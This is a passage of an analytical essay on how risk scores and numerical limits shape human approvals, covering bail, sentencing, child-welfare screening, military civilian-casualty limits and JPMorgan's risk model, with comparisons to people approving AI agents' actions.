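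In the bail cases, the score made decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. In the researchers' simulations, this shift made decisions somewhat more accurate and reduced detention for both black and white defendants. Detention fell more for white defendants, so the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about the total number of people in jail might well consider the overall result an improvement.

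Nobody chose either shift as a policy, and the volunteers do not seem to have noticed either one. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not see it.

Another possible explanation for the loan result is that the estimators copied the score onto their answer sheets without quite believing it, while the deciders, who didn't have to write down a number, went on thinking of borrowers as fairly risky. The theory about scales would predict this, and the explanation requires no change in the weight given to risk. Green and Chen report that their data rule out some alternatives, such as the score making people more confident in their estimates. But they never measured the deciders' beliefs, so their design can't fully exclude this one. Under either explanation, an organisation that introduced the score to get more loans approved would not have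 got the result it wanted.

Studies that record only decisions can't separate a change in people's view of the risk from a change in how much they think it should matter. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. A risk assessment made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a well-off one. Either change could explain the result.

Seeing a score sometimes has little effect on people's decisions. In a 2019 experiment, Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi asked laypeople to predict whether real defendants would reoffend. Advice from a machine changed their predictions only slightly, mostly towards predicting that defendants would not reoffend. Telling participants the true outcome after each case did not make them follow the advice more, even though the advice was on average slightly more accurate than real judges.

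### Surgeons who changed their estimates but not their decisions

In a randomised trial from 2016, Greg Sacks and colleagues gave 779 surgeons four cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. About half also saw figures from a risk calculator. For a patient who had lost blood supply to the bowel, the calculator estimated a 25% chance of death or a serious complication from surgery. Surgeons estimated 65% on average without the calculator and 44% with it. For a patient with appendicitis, the calculator gave 5%, and surgeons averaged 24% without it and 13% with it. In both cases, seeing the calculator's figure moved the average estimate a little over halfway towards it.

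Yet the two groups were equally willing to operate, averaging 3.7 on a five-point scale across the four cases. The better estimate may rightly have changed nothing, since a surgeon who believes the patient will die without an operation should operate whether the estimated risk is 44% or 65%. Or the surgeons may have changed the number they reported without changing their sense of the danger. Unlike most studies, the trial asked about both estimates and decisions, but a decision that the estimate doesn't affect can't show whether people use the estimate well.

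The same distinction applies to strikes. A commander may accept that an attack will hurt 12 people instead of 6 and approve it anyway because the target is important. Someone who sees only the signed approval can't tell whether the commander considered the number or failed to take it in.

### Experiments on killing

Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments in 2024 on how people respond to a robot's advice about who is an enemy. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw images briefly, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard the robot's opinion. They could change their answer before deciding whether to kill. The robot's opinions were random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants usually reversed their judgment, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

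This is automation bias that did measurable harm, because people gave up correct answers. Deferring may still have been reasonable, since the images were hard to remember and a person who believed the robot was right 80% of the time would have been sensible to trust it. The experiment shows how easily unreliable advice overrides an uncertain first impression. To show that people over-trust advice whose quality they know, researchers would have to tell them its error rate or let them learn it.

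In their 2024 study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course that introduces staff to a tool could therefore leave them more trusting of it than before, though the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

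In both experiments the advice was about identity. Two other studies kept the target fixed and varied the danger to bystanders.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) asked 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics whether a planned killing of suspected terrorists was proportionate. Each read one of 16 versions of the plan. Moving the attack from an urban to a non-urban area raised the chance of a "proportionate" verdict by 23.7 percentage points, and changing the goal from punishment to prevention raised it by 20 points. The severity of the attack to be prevented made no significant difference. Neither did putting the suspects on a motorcycle instead of in a car, although a motorcycle was less likely to carry an innocent passenger.

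Hawks were also more likely than doves to call a plan proportionate, although the researchers found no sign that the two groups processed the facts differently. A numerical estimate might give them something to agree on, or it might equally give them a number to anchor on. The experiment didn't test either possibility, because every version described danger only in words.

*What I don't know can hurt you*, by Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, is the study that comes closest to varying a casualty estimate. The researchers told Americans about a pilot who could kill an Islamic State chemical-weapons maker in a farmhouse, but would also kill a second person inside. In the first experiment, with 464 people, 24% said the pilot should fire when the second person was an innocent civilian, 78% when it was another fighter, and 58.5% when nothing was known about the person.

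In a follow-up with 93 people, 61% guessed that the unknown person belonged to Islamic State. Those who endorsed the strike put the chance at 71% on average, and those who opposed it at 46%. The follow-up doesn't show whether participants approved because they assumed the person was an enemy, or assumed it to justify approving. In a further experiment, people assumed the person was an enemy about as often in a war between two invented countries as in the real conflict.

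Danielson and colleagues then replaced the blank with a number, telling each of 297 people the chance, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, that the second person was in Islamic State. The expected number of civilian deaths therefore ranged from one at 0% to zero at 100%.

| Stated chance that the bystander is a fighter | Expected civilian deaths | Share who would fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 30% |
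| 40% | 0.6 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 40% |

Support rose as the expected deaths fell, and the trend was clear across the whole range. The individual figures are much less certain because each comes from fewer than 35 people. Support in the 50% group, for example, could plausibly lie between 21% and 61%. The figures are therefore too imprecise to show that the apparent jump between 40% and 50% is real, or that a stated 50% made people more cautious than no information did. The target had also changed from a chemical-weapons maker to a leader.

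The experiment shows that laypeople respond in the right direction to a stated probability of killing a civilian. It doesn't show anchoring, because the number was the only evidence about the bystander and participants had every reason to use it. A test of anchoring would have to give everyone the same surveillance report, vary only the estimate attached to it, and tell some participants that the estimate came from a poor source. None of these experiments did so, and none varied a count of expected casualties, such as 6 or 14.

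### From volunteers to commanders

Green and Chen give two reasons to take results from laypeople seriously. First, judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople, and in some experiments financial professionals show them more strongly. Second, laypeople who used risk scores in earlier experiments behaved much as real judges were later found to behave.

Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary signs that legal expertise affects how strongly people anchor, but expertise made Englich's judges more confident without making them anchor less. Green and Chen cite research in which experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts than laypeople did. Expertise seems to matter, but it isn't clear in which direction, so we can't simply assume that an effect found in laypeople will be smaller in professionals.

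Averages may also hide how people use scores at work. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of child-welfare discussions and found that staff disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

The experiments also differ from real approvals in time and stakes. Volunteers in Green and Chen's experiment spent about 19 minutes on the whole session, and their decisions didn't affect whether anyone went to jail. Green and Chen point out that real bail decisions often take only a few minutes, so the pace may not be far off. But a single session can't show how an approver would behave after seeing 500 estimates, or after approving a strike on a low estimate and later seeing photographs of the dead.

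Vignettes also make the target's identity certain. Danielson's participants knew from the text that the man in the farmhouse made chemical weapons. Like the casualty worksheet, the experiment left out the chance of misidentification.

The most important omission may be that participants had only two options, to fire or hold fire, or to detain or release. A commander who distrusts an estimate of 6 can also ask where the population figure came from, send a drone for another look, or wait until morning. A low number might do the most harm by making such checks seem unnecessary, and an experiment that offers only "yes" and "no" cannot detect that.

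## Judges and child-welfare screeners who work with risk scores

Unlike the volunteers in most experiments, judges and child-welfare screeners usually have information beyond the score, and they may face public criticism if a decision goes badly. Several American states and counties have introduced scores in ways that let researchers compare decisions made with and without them. Officials there changed some of their decisions in response to the scores but rejected a large share of the recommendations.

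### How a score becomes a recommendation

Most court scores are checklists with points. Developers take the records of past defendants, work out which facts best predicted a missed hearing or a new arrest, and give each fact points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the tool that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions about the defendant's criminal record, the current charge and personal circumstances such as a verified local address. The points added up to a total from 0 to 24, with totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer told the judge only the risk level. From June 2011, state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which is money a defendant must post to leave jail.

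The bands obscure how close or far apart defendants' scores were. Those with 13 and 14 points had different labels, while those with 6 and 13 shared one. The recommendation was a policy choice that did not follow from the statistics. The legislature's cut-off covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

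Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Its nine inputs are age and eight facts about the defendant's criminal history, and its developers used past data to weight them, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Race and gender are not among the inputs. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, along with a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula then turns these into a bail recommendation.

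Simple checklists can predict about as well as much more complex models. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite research in which a rule using only age and earlier missed hearings predicted missed court dates nearly as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Megan Stevenson compared Kentucky's bail decisions before and after the 2011 law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and crimes by released defendants went up a little. Supporters of such tools had hoped for more releases without more crime.

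Her before-and-after comparison can't show whether the judges were responding to the risk levels or to the recommendation. Albright could separate the two because judges already had access to the risk levels before the law. The law added a recommendation only for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, so high-risk defendants served as a comparison group. For defendants who now had the recommendation, the rate of release without money bail had been 31%, and it rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group.

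Albright found a similar pattern close to the cut-off. The recommendation raised release without money bail by 7.6 percentage points there, from a base of 16%. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made them compulsory, so part of this effect could come from the levels rather than the recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 81% of cases, and correcting for this lowers the effect to 6.2 points.

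The most telling cases are people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk points. Judges learned nothing new about them from the label "low risk", yet release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright attributes the rise to judges expecting the legislature to take part of the blame for a bad outcome now that they had a recommendation to follow. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit judges taking the recommendation as a sign of what other people considered normal, and court records can't show which it was.

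Judges still required money bail or ordered detention in more than half of the cases where the law recommended release without money bail. To override the recommendation, they only had to say a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk". The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for black defendants, which opened a racial gap between people with identical scores. Most of this gap arose because judges who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

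### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. Its sentencing commission analysed 1,500 past cases to find what predicted a new felony conviction within three years, and set a cut-off that selected the 25% with the lowest risk. From July 2002, a box on the front page of the sentencing worksheet showed the judge whether, under this formula, the commission recommended an alternative punishment.

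To find out whether judges used the score, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who had nearly the same risk. Those on the low-risk side were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To find the overall effect, they compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. They found no change in how many people went to jail or prison, or for how long. Judges had shortened sentences for low scorers and lengthened them for high scorers.

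Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the right people. Fewer than half of the offenders whom the formula recommended for diversion received it, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise report no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

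The judges' treatment of young people explains part of this. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young offenders get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. The judges were not necessarily misjudging the risk, because they also cared about how much an offender deserved punishment, which the score did not measure.

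Stevenson and Doleac tested whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the benefit. They found that it made them less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing. They also tried to build a better score, but its predictions still explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Even so, both the original score and theirs sorted many offenders usefully by risk.

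These averages hide wide differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, a study in the California Law Review, found that Virginia's judges varied greatly in how they used the score and disagreed about whether it belonged in sentencing.

### Two randomised trials of one score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk gave each case the next number in sequence, which determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a larger trial in four Utah counties, which randomly assigned defendants to judges with or without the PSA.

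Researchers can calculate the formula's recommendation even when the judge never sees it, so they can measure how often the two agree without the score influencing the judge. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the two papers.

| Recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: release without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
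| Dane County: cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah: release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: something stricter | 85% | 84% |

The two courts used the same score, but decisions in Dane County were usually more lenient than the formula recommended, while those in Utah were much harsher. Seeing the score moved decisions towards the recommendation in three of the four rows, but never by more than about nine points. Utah judges who saw a recommendation to release still imposed cash bail 72% of the time.

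In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail on about 25% of defendants with or without the risk score, and the score did not make the decisions more accurate. A decision counted as a mistake if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override. Always following the formula would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model available in 2024 also gave worse results.

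*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial covered only one judge, and uses simulated judges to examine how judges' individual habits could distort the estimated effect. Because judges differed so much in Virginia, relying on one judge seriously limits what the trial shows about judges in general.

In Utah, the score lowered the share of defendants given cash bail from about 82% to 76%. The rearrest rates that Imai and colleagues report for each type of case combine to about 16% within two years without the score and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm one assigns to each outcome, and the decisions made with the score look better the more harm one thinks cash bail itself does.

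Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score forecasts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but doesn't show whether bail would change it. If two defendants each have a 30% risk, one might commit a crime with or without bail, while bail might stop the other. A judge who imposes bail on both because of their scores can prevent a crime only in the second case.

In both trials, these comparisons pool cases from the whole study period, so they can't show whether judges' use of the score declined over time, as it did in Kentucky and Virginia.

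Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, in 2014 along with other policy changes. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. Because the county made these changes together, it is unclear how much the score contributed.

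### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study what officials do when a risk score is wrong. The studies above don't show this, because nobody knows the right score for a defendant.

Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. They decide whether to send an investigator or screen the report out. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records on the family to predict, among other things, whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

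For a time, the software computed some of its inputs incorrectly, so screeners saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores, which let them compare families who had the same displayed score but different correct ones. If screeners had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have treated these families alike.

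Child-welfare screeners changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But when a fault made the tool display a wrong score, they were less likely to follow it, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They did not catch every error, and the fault was not a proper experiment, since it affected only families with certain kinds of records. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which is what the tool should have displayed, not the child's true risk.

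The screeners could resist the score because they had other evidence. They had heard or read the caller's account, which the tool didn't use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the tool had missed an earlier case, a screener could still find it. The officers who reviewed the school in Minab as a target reportedly had only the outdated information, so they had no similar way to check it.

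Besides correcting for the fault, screeners reduced a racial disparity. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that if the county had followed the Allegheny tool alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about black and white children would have been 20%. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9%.

More recent research suggests that a score can help even when staff don't follow it closely. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which giving child-welfare workers a score reduced harm to children, although the workers did not simply adopt its ranking. This fits Eiermann and colleagues' finding that staff disregarded mid-range scores. Even if staff ignore most scores, the few extreme ones may still lead them to look more closely at those cases.

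### Calibration, and errors that fall unequally

Officials rarely receive a calibrated probability. Virginia's worksheet ranked offenders without giving their chance of reoffending, and a Kentucky judge heard only a label such as "moderate". In Allegheny County, a score of 20 meant that the family was in the top band of predicted risk, not that 20% or any other share of such children would come to harm. Researchers can later calculate how often reoffending or harm occurred in each band, but an official who has only the label has to guess.

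Such checks usually find that higher scores go with worse outcomes. Among Utah defendants whom judges released without cash bail and without seeing the PSA, police rearrested about 10% of those for whom the formula would also have recommended release and 17% of the others. Advancing Pretrial, a website that promotes the PSA, summarises a Fulton County study that found a similar relationship and no evidence of added bias by race or sex. But *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) tested the PSA on 164,597 Kentucky cases and found that race affected how well the score for missing court predicted missed hearings.

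All of these checks suffer from selective labels, and child-welfare scores have a further problem. The Allegheny tool predicts removal from home, which the county decides. If the county removes some children too readily, a perfectly calibrated score will predict those removals without measuring the danger to the child.

A score can also be equally well calibrated for two groups but produce very different errors for each. In this invented example, each group has 100 people, and each of the two labels corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

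| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled low risk | 80 people, 8 reoffend (10%) | 40 people, 4 reoffend (10%) |
| Labelled high risk | 20 people, 10 reoffend (50%) | 60 people, 30 reoffend (50%) |
| People who don't reoffend but have the high label | 10 of 82 (12%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| People who reoffend but have the low label | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |

A harmless person in group B is almost four times as likely to get the high label as a harmless person in group A. This happens because more people in group B reoffend, 34 compared with 18 in group A, so more of the group gets the high label, including more of its harmless members.

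Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends and v is the share of its high-risk members who do, then

**false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false-negative rate)**

The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, and the false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. If two groups have different overall reoffending rates, but people labelled high risk reoffend at the same rate in both, the groups can't have equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates unless the high-risk label is never wrong. A designer can equalise one of these error rates by moving the cut-off for one group, but then some people with the same estimated risk will get different labels. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents' actions. If commands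 that touch a live database do harm more often than edits to a test file, a calibrated score with a single threshold will usually stop a larger share of harmless database commands than of harmless edits.

### Why officials override scores, and what approvers of agents have

No study has given the same cases to officials at work and to volunteers in a laboratory, so any explanation of the difference between the two groups is partly conjecture. The difference is also one of degree, since Kentucky's judges did respond to the recommendation and some volunteers barely changed their judgments.

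Officials already have habits when they start using risk scores. The judges Stevenson studied had been setting bail for years, and they gradually returned to their old practice. Such experience makes people harder to sway, but it doesn't necessarily make them right, because a judge seldom learns that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A programmer who approves an agent's actions may know the project well enough to spot a bad command at once, but someone who uses an agent because they can't program lacks that knowledge. An approver who has accepted more than nine prompts in ten, as Anthropic's users did, has had little practice refusing them.

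Judging by Allegheny County, independent evidence seems to matter most for catching errors. An approver of agent actions has some, since they can usually see the command and often open the files it would change. But the explanation of why the command is necessary tends to come from the agent, so a mistake in the agent's understanding will appear in both the command and the explanation. An approver who makes hundreds of decisions a day also has far less time for each than a screener who looks up a family's history.

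Officials sometimes override a score because they have a goal it doesn't measure, as Virginia's judges did with young offenders. The person approving an agent's action also has other goals, but these usually favour approval, because they asked for the task and want it finished. Refusing delays them immediately, while the harm from approving is uncertain and may fall on somebody else.

Fear of blame pushes judges towards caution. Virginia's judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Albright describes how the district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. This fear may partly explain why Utah's judges rejected so many recommendations to release. Fear of blame can also make officials follow a score that protects them.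 Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, but sentences fell overall after its introduction, possibly because a low score made leniency safer for the judge.

Someone who approves an agent's actions on a personal computer has little of this fear, since no voter or newspaper will ask about the decision. An engineer who lets an agent change a company's live systems may have more, because the logs record who approved what. But unlike a judge, the engineer may also hear complaints for stopping harmless work, and can easily cite a low harm estimate to defend letting it continue.

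## How a number can take over responsibility for an approval

After an approval goes wrong, an engineer who points to a low harm estimate may be giving the reason for the approval or using the estimate to avoid giving one, and the words can be the same. Scholars of bureaucracy, ethics and automation have tried to explain when people use numbers to avoid giving reasons. We can partly test their ideas against two well-documented histories, one of a casualty limit and one of a bank's risk limit.

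### Why officials like to decide by numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide" and argued that officials turn to it mainly when outsiders distrust them. A politician can defend a choice by pointing to the voters, but a civil servant accused of bias needs another defence, and a numerical rule looks impersonal.

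His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs but left the Corps a lot of freedom in calculating them. When railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps responded with ever more detailed rules for counting benefits. British actuaries in the 1850s had more standing. They told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgment of whether an insurance company was sound, and they kept most of their discretion. Porter wasn't accusing anyone of fraud, and a rule that protects an official from criticism can also protect the public from favouritism.

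Porter explains why officials want numbers but not when using them becomes wrong, a question the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham address in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). In their account, people launder their agency when they hand part of a decision to a technology or process and let it stop others from demanding an explanation for bad results. One of their examples is a school district that judged teachers by scores from a company's secret formula. The district had chosen the formula and decided how much the scores would matter, but a teacher who asked for an explanation could get only a number. This can be laundering even if the score was accurate, but only if somebody was responsible for the outcome, which excludes cases where nobody could have controlled it.

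Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the reverse problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame to protect the system and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. An approver may be able to deflect questions by pointing to the estimate, or may be blamed for signing off in place of the people who built the tool and set the threshold.

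*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) applies similar concerns to military targeting. Dorsey argues that armed forces increasingly reduce the proportionality judgment to statistical models and numerical thresholds such as the NCV, and that AI tools then add speed and scale. People tend to treat the tools' errors as harmless because a human is supposed to catch them, but the tools also influence that person's judgment. The result may be an unlawful strike that an algorithm appears to justify. Dorsey argues from law and doctrine and doesn't measure how often this happens.

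### Four ways to lose track of who decided

A number can most simply take over responsibility when people read a limit as permission. With an NCV of 10, an estimate of 10 determines only who may approve the strike, not whether it is acceptable. Jason Wright, a US military lawyer, points out that commanders have to minimise civilian harm as well as keep it proportionate. Suppose a planner can destroy a warehouse with either of two bombs at the same risk to the mission, one with 2 expected casualties and one with 6. Both are within the limit, but the law requires the bomb with 2 expected casualties. Staff who check only whether an estimate is within the limit will never compare the two.

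Wright saw something similar while advising a divisional headquarters in Iraq in 2007 and 2008. *'Excessive' ambiguity* (Wright, 2012) reports that American forces relied almost exclusively on their own rules of engagement to judge targets and proportionality, and that instructors rarely told legal advisers in training to apply the law itself first. This is one officer's experience, but he was well placed to see the problem.

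People can also change the inputs or the model until the estimate passes. In the casualty formula, they could change the population density or the measured distance to a neighbouring building. Officials have done this with other measures. In Vietnam, US advisers graded how firmly the government controlled each hamlet, and pressure to report progress distorted the grades.

Even when every calculation is honest, strikes that exceed a harm limit can pass if analysts recheck only the unwelcome results. Suppose 100 planned strikes would each hurt 10 people and the limit is 9, so none should pass. The analysts' method gives 8 half the time and 12 half the time, which is right on average. Fifty strikes pass. The analysts conscientiously recheck the 50 that failed, and half of those now come out at 8, bringing the total that pass to 75. A second round of rechecking brings it to 87 or 88.

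An approver who receives only a label such as "5 Low" sees neither the numbers behind it nor the people involved. Whoever set the limit made much of the decision, but the label gives the approver no reason to think of that person. The analyst's doubts about an old photograph also tend to be left out.

Finally, an organisation can divide an approval so that each person is responsible for one step. An intelligence officer identifies the building, an analyst estimates casualties, a lawyer checks that the plan follows the rules, and the commander relies on all three. Each can do the job properly while nobody asks whether the steps fit together. After the Minab school strike, Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data. That may be true, but it doesn't settle who was responsible for acting on data that old.

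AI agents make such divisions easier. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that a company can have an agent carry out a task but remains responsible for the result. They also describe "rule debt", which builds up when decision rules move from managed software into an agent's instructions. A rule about when to escalate an insurance claim may then have no formal owner, version history or record of testing. A harm threshold written into a prompt would fit this description well. The paper is theoretical, with illustrations but no data.

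### The casualty limit, from Kandahar to Mosul

The NCV grew out of an argument over whether to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed CIA drone found him leaving a house in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell at the time, told Defense Daily that the general in charge wanted to strike. A lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida said no, because four unidentified people stood near Omar. Gersten and his colleagues had watched Omar for three days and were sure the four were bodyguards, but couldn't prove it. Omar drove away, and US forces never killed him.

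Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. According to Gersten, commanders wanted the numbers mainly to use against "the lawyers and other second guessers". If the limit for a target was six and there were four people around him, the commander could strike and the lawyer would have to stand down.

A limit of six would have ended the argument in Kandahar about who the four people were without settling it, because nobody would have needed to find out. But it wouldn't have removed the decision, because the President and the head of Central Command would have decided beforehand that killing Omar was worth up to six civilian lives. That is more open than arguing over a video feed, provided they were willing to defend the decision afterwards. Gersten, recalling events of about twenty years earlier, disliked the system for a different reason. He thought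 a fixed number couldn't allow for the confusion and speed of war.

Accounts differ on when the NCV began, apparently because some date the numerical limits and others date the term. The limits go back to the months after the Omar strike, while the term was in use by 2011, according to Defense Daily.

The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. Marc Garlasco, the former targeting officer, said in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion* that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", while at 30 planners had to go to President Bush or Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. This is a clear example of a limit that people had come to read as permission. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) quotes a written question from Senator John Kerry that gives the limit as 50. The question also mentions more than 50 strikes, so Kerry's staff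 may have confused the number of strikes with the limit.

Business Insider cites Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain*, in which General Michael Moseley reports that commanders asked for clearance to exceed the limit at least fifty times and were never refused. Human Rights Watch found that 50 strikes on top Iraqi leaders killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets. These may not be exactly the same strikes, but if they overlap substantially, reviewers were approving high expected casualties for an advantage the strikes did not produce.

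Planners estimated how many civilians a strike would hurt, and a threshold determined who had to look at the estimate. The chance that the leader was in the building had neither a number nor a threshold, though it matters just as much to the decision. A strike with a 5% chance of killing its target has a twentieth of the expected benefit of one certain to kill him. By drawing attention to casualties, the threshold may have made it easier to overlook how weak the case for striking was.

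In the campaign against Islamic State, the limit for most targets was zero, and Defense Daily reports that the military did not relax it until the end of 2016. Common Dreams (2016), citing USA Today, dates the change to the autumn of 2015, after which the war's commander, Sean MacFarland, could order strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians without asking Central Command. Limits varied by target, so both accounts may be partly right.

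Gersten was MacFarland's deputy for operations. When he wanted to go above the limit, to 14 or 15 for example, he at first called MacFarland, who eventually told him to call Central Command directly. Gersten sometimes woke its head, Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night. By Gersten's account, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best.

Austin could have approved every request without rubber-stamping them, because officers who knew what he would refuse may not have woken him up to ask for it. Fifty requests without a refusal are also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 6%, by the same 3/n formula that applies to clean safety records. Gersten, however, thought Austin was handing the proportionality judgment back to the commander in the field. If so, the phone call added a senior officer's name to the decision but no second judgment, and each man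 could later say the other was responsible.

The Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018, but may not have given up the practice. Veterans of military operations who defend the system on the law site Just Security write that only the term has gone, and that the authority to approve a strike still depends on "tolerance levels for civilian casualties" in the rules of engagement. The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had stopped using NCVs. Both statements could be true if commanders now set limits for each operation under another name. Outsiders can't check, because such rules are usually classified.

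### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, was over its risk limit. Within days, a new formula brought it back under the limit. The office's traders in London held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed these events in its report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

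The limit applied to value at risk (VaR), here an estimate of the one-day loss that a portfolio should exceed on about one day in twenty. The office's limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million. In mid-January the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit for four days in a row. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase of the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, and its estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million.

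The switch changed only how the bank measured the portfolio's risk. With room under the limit again, the traders kept buying, and the portfolio tripled from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. It lost at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the published $67 million to $129 million.

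A task force at the bank later found an arithmetic mistake in the spreadsheets behind the new model. The modeller meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average. A move from 100 to 110 should have counted as 9.5% (10 ÷ 105) but counted as 4.8% (10 ÷ 210). VaR rises and falls with the size of these movements, so the mistake would roughly halve the estimate wherever it applied.

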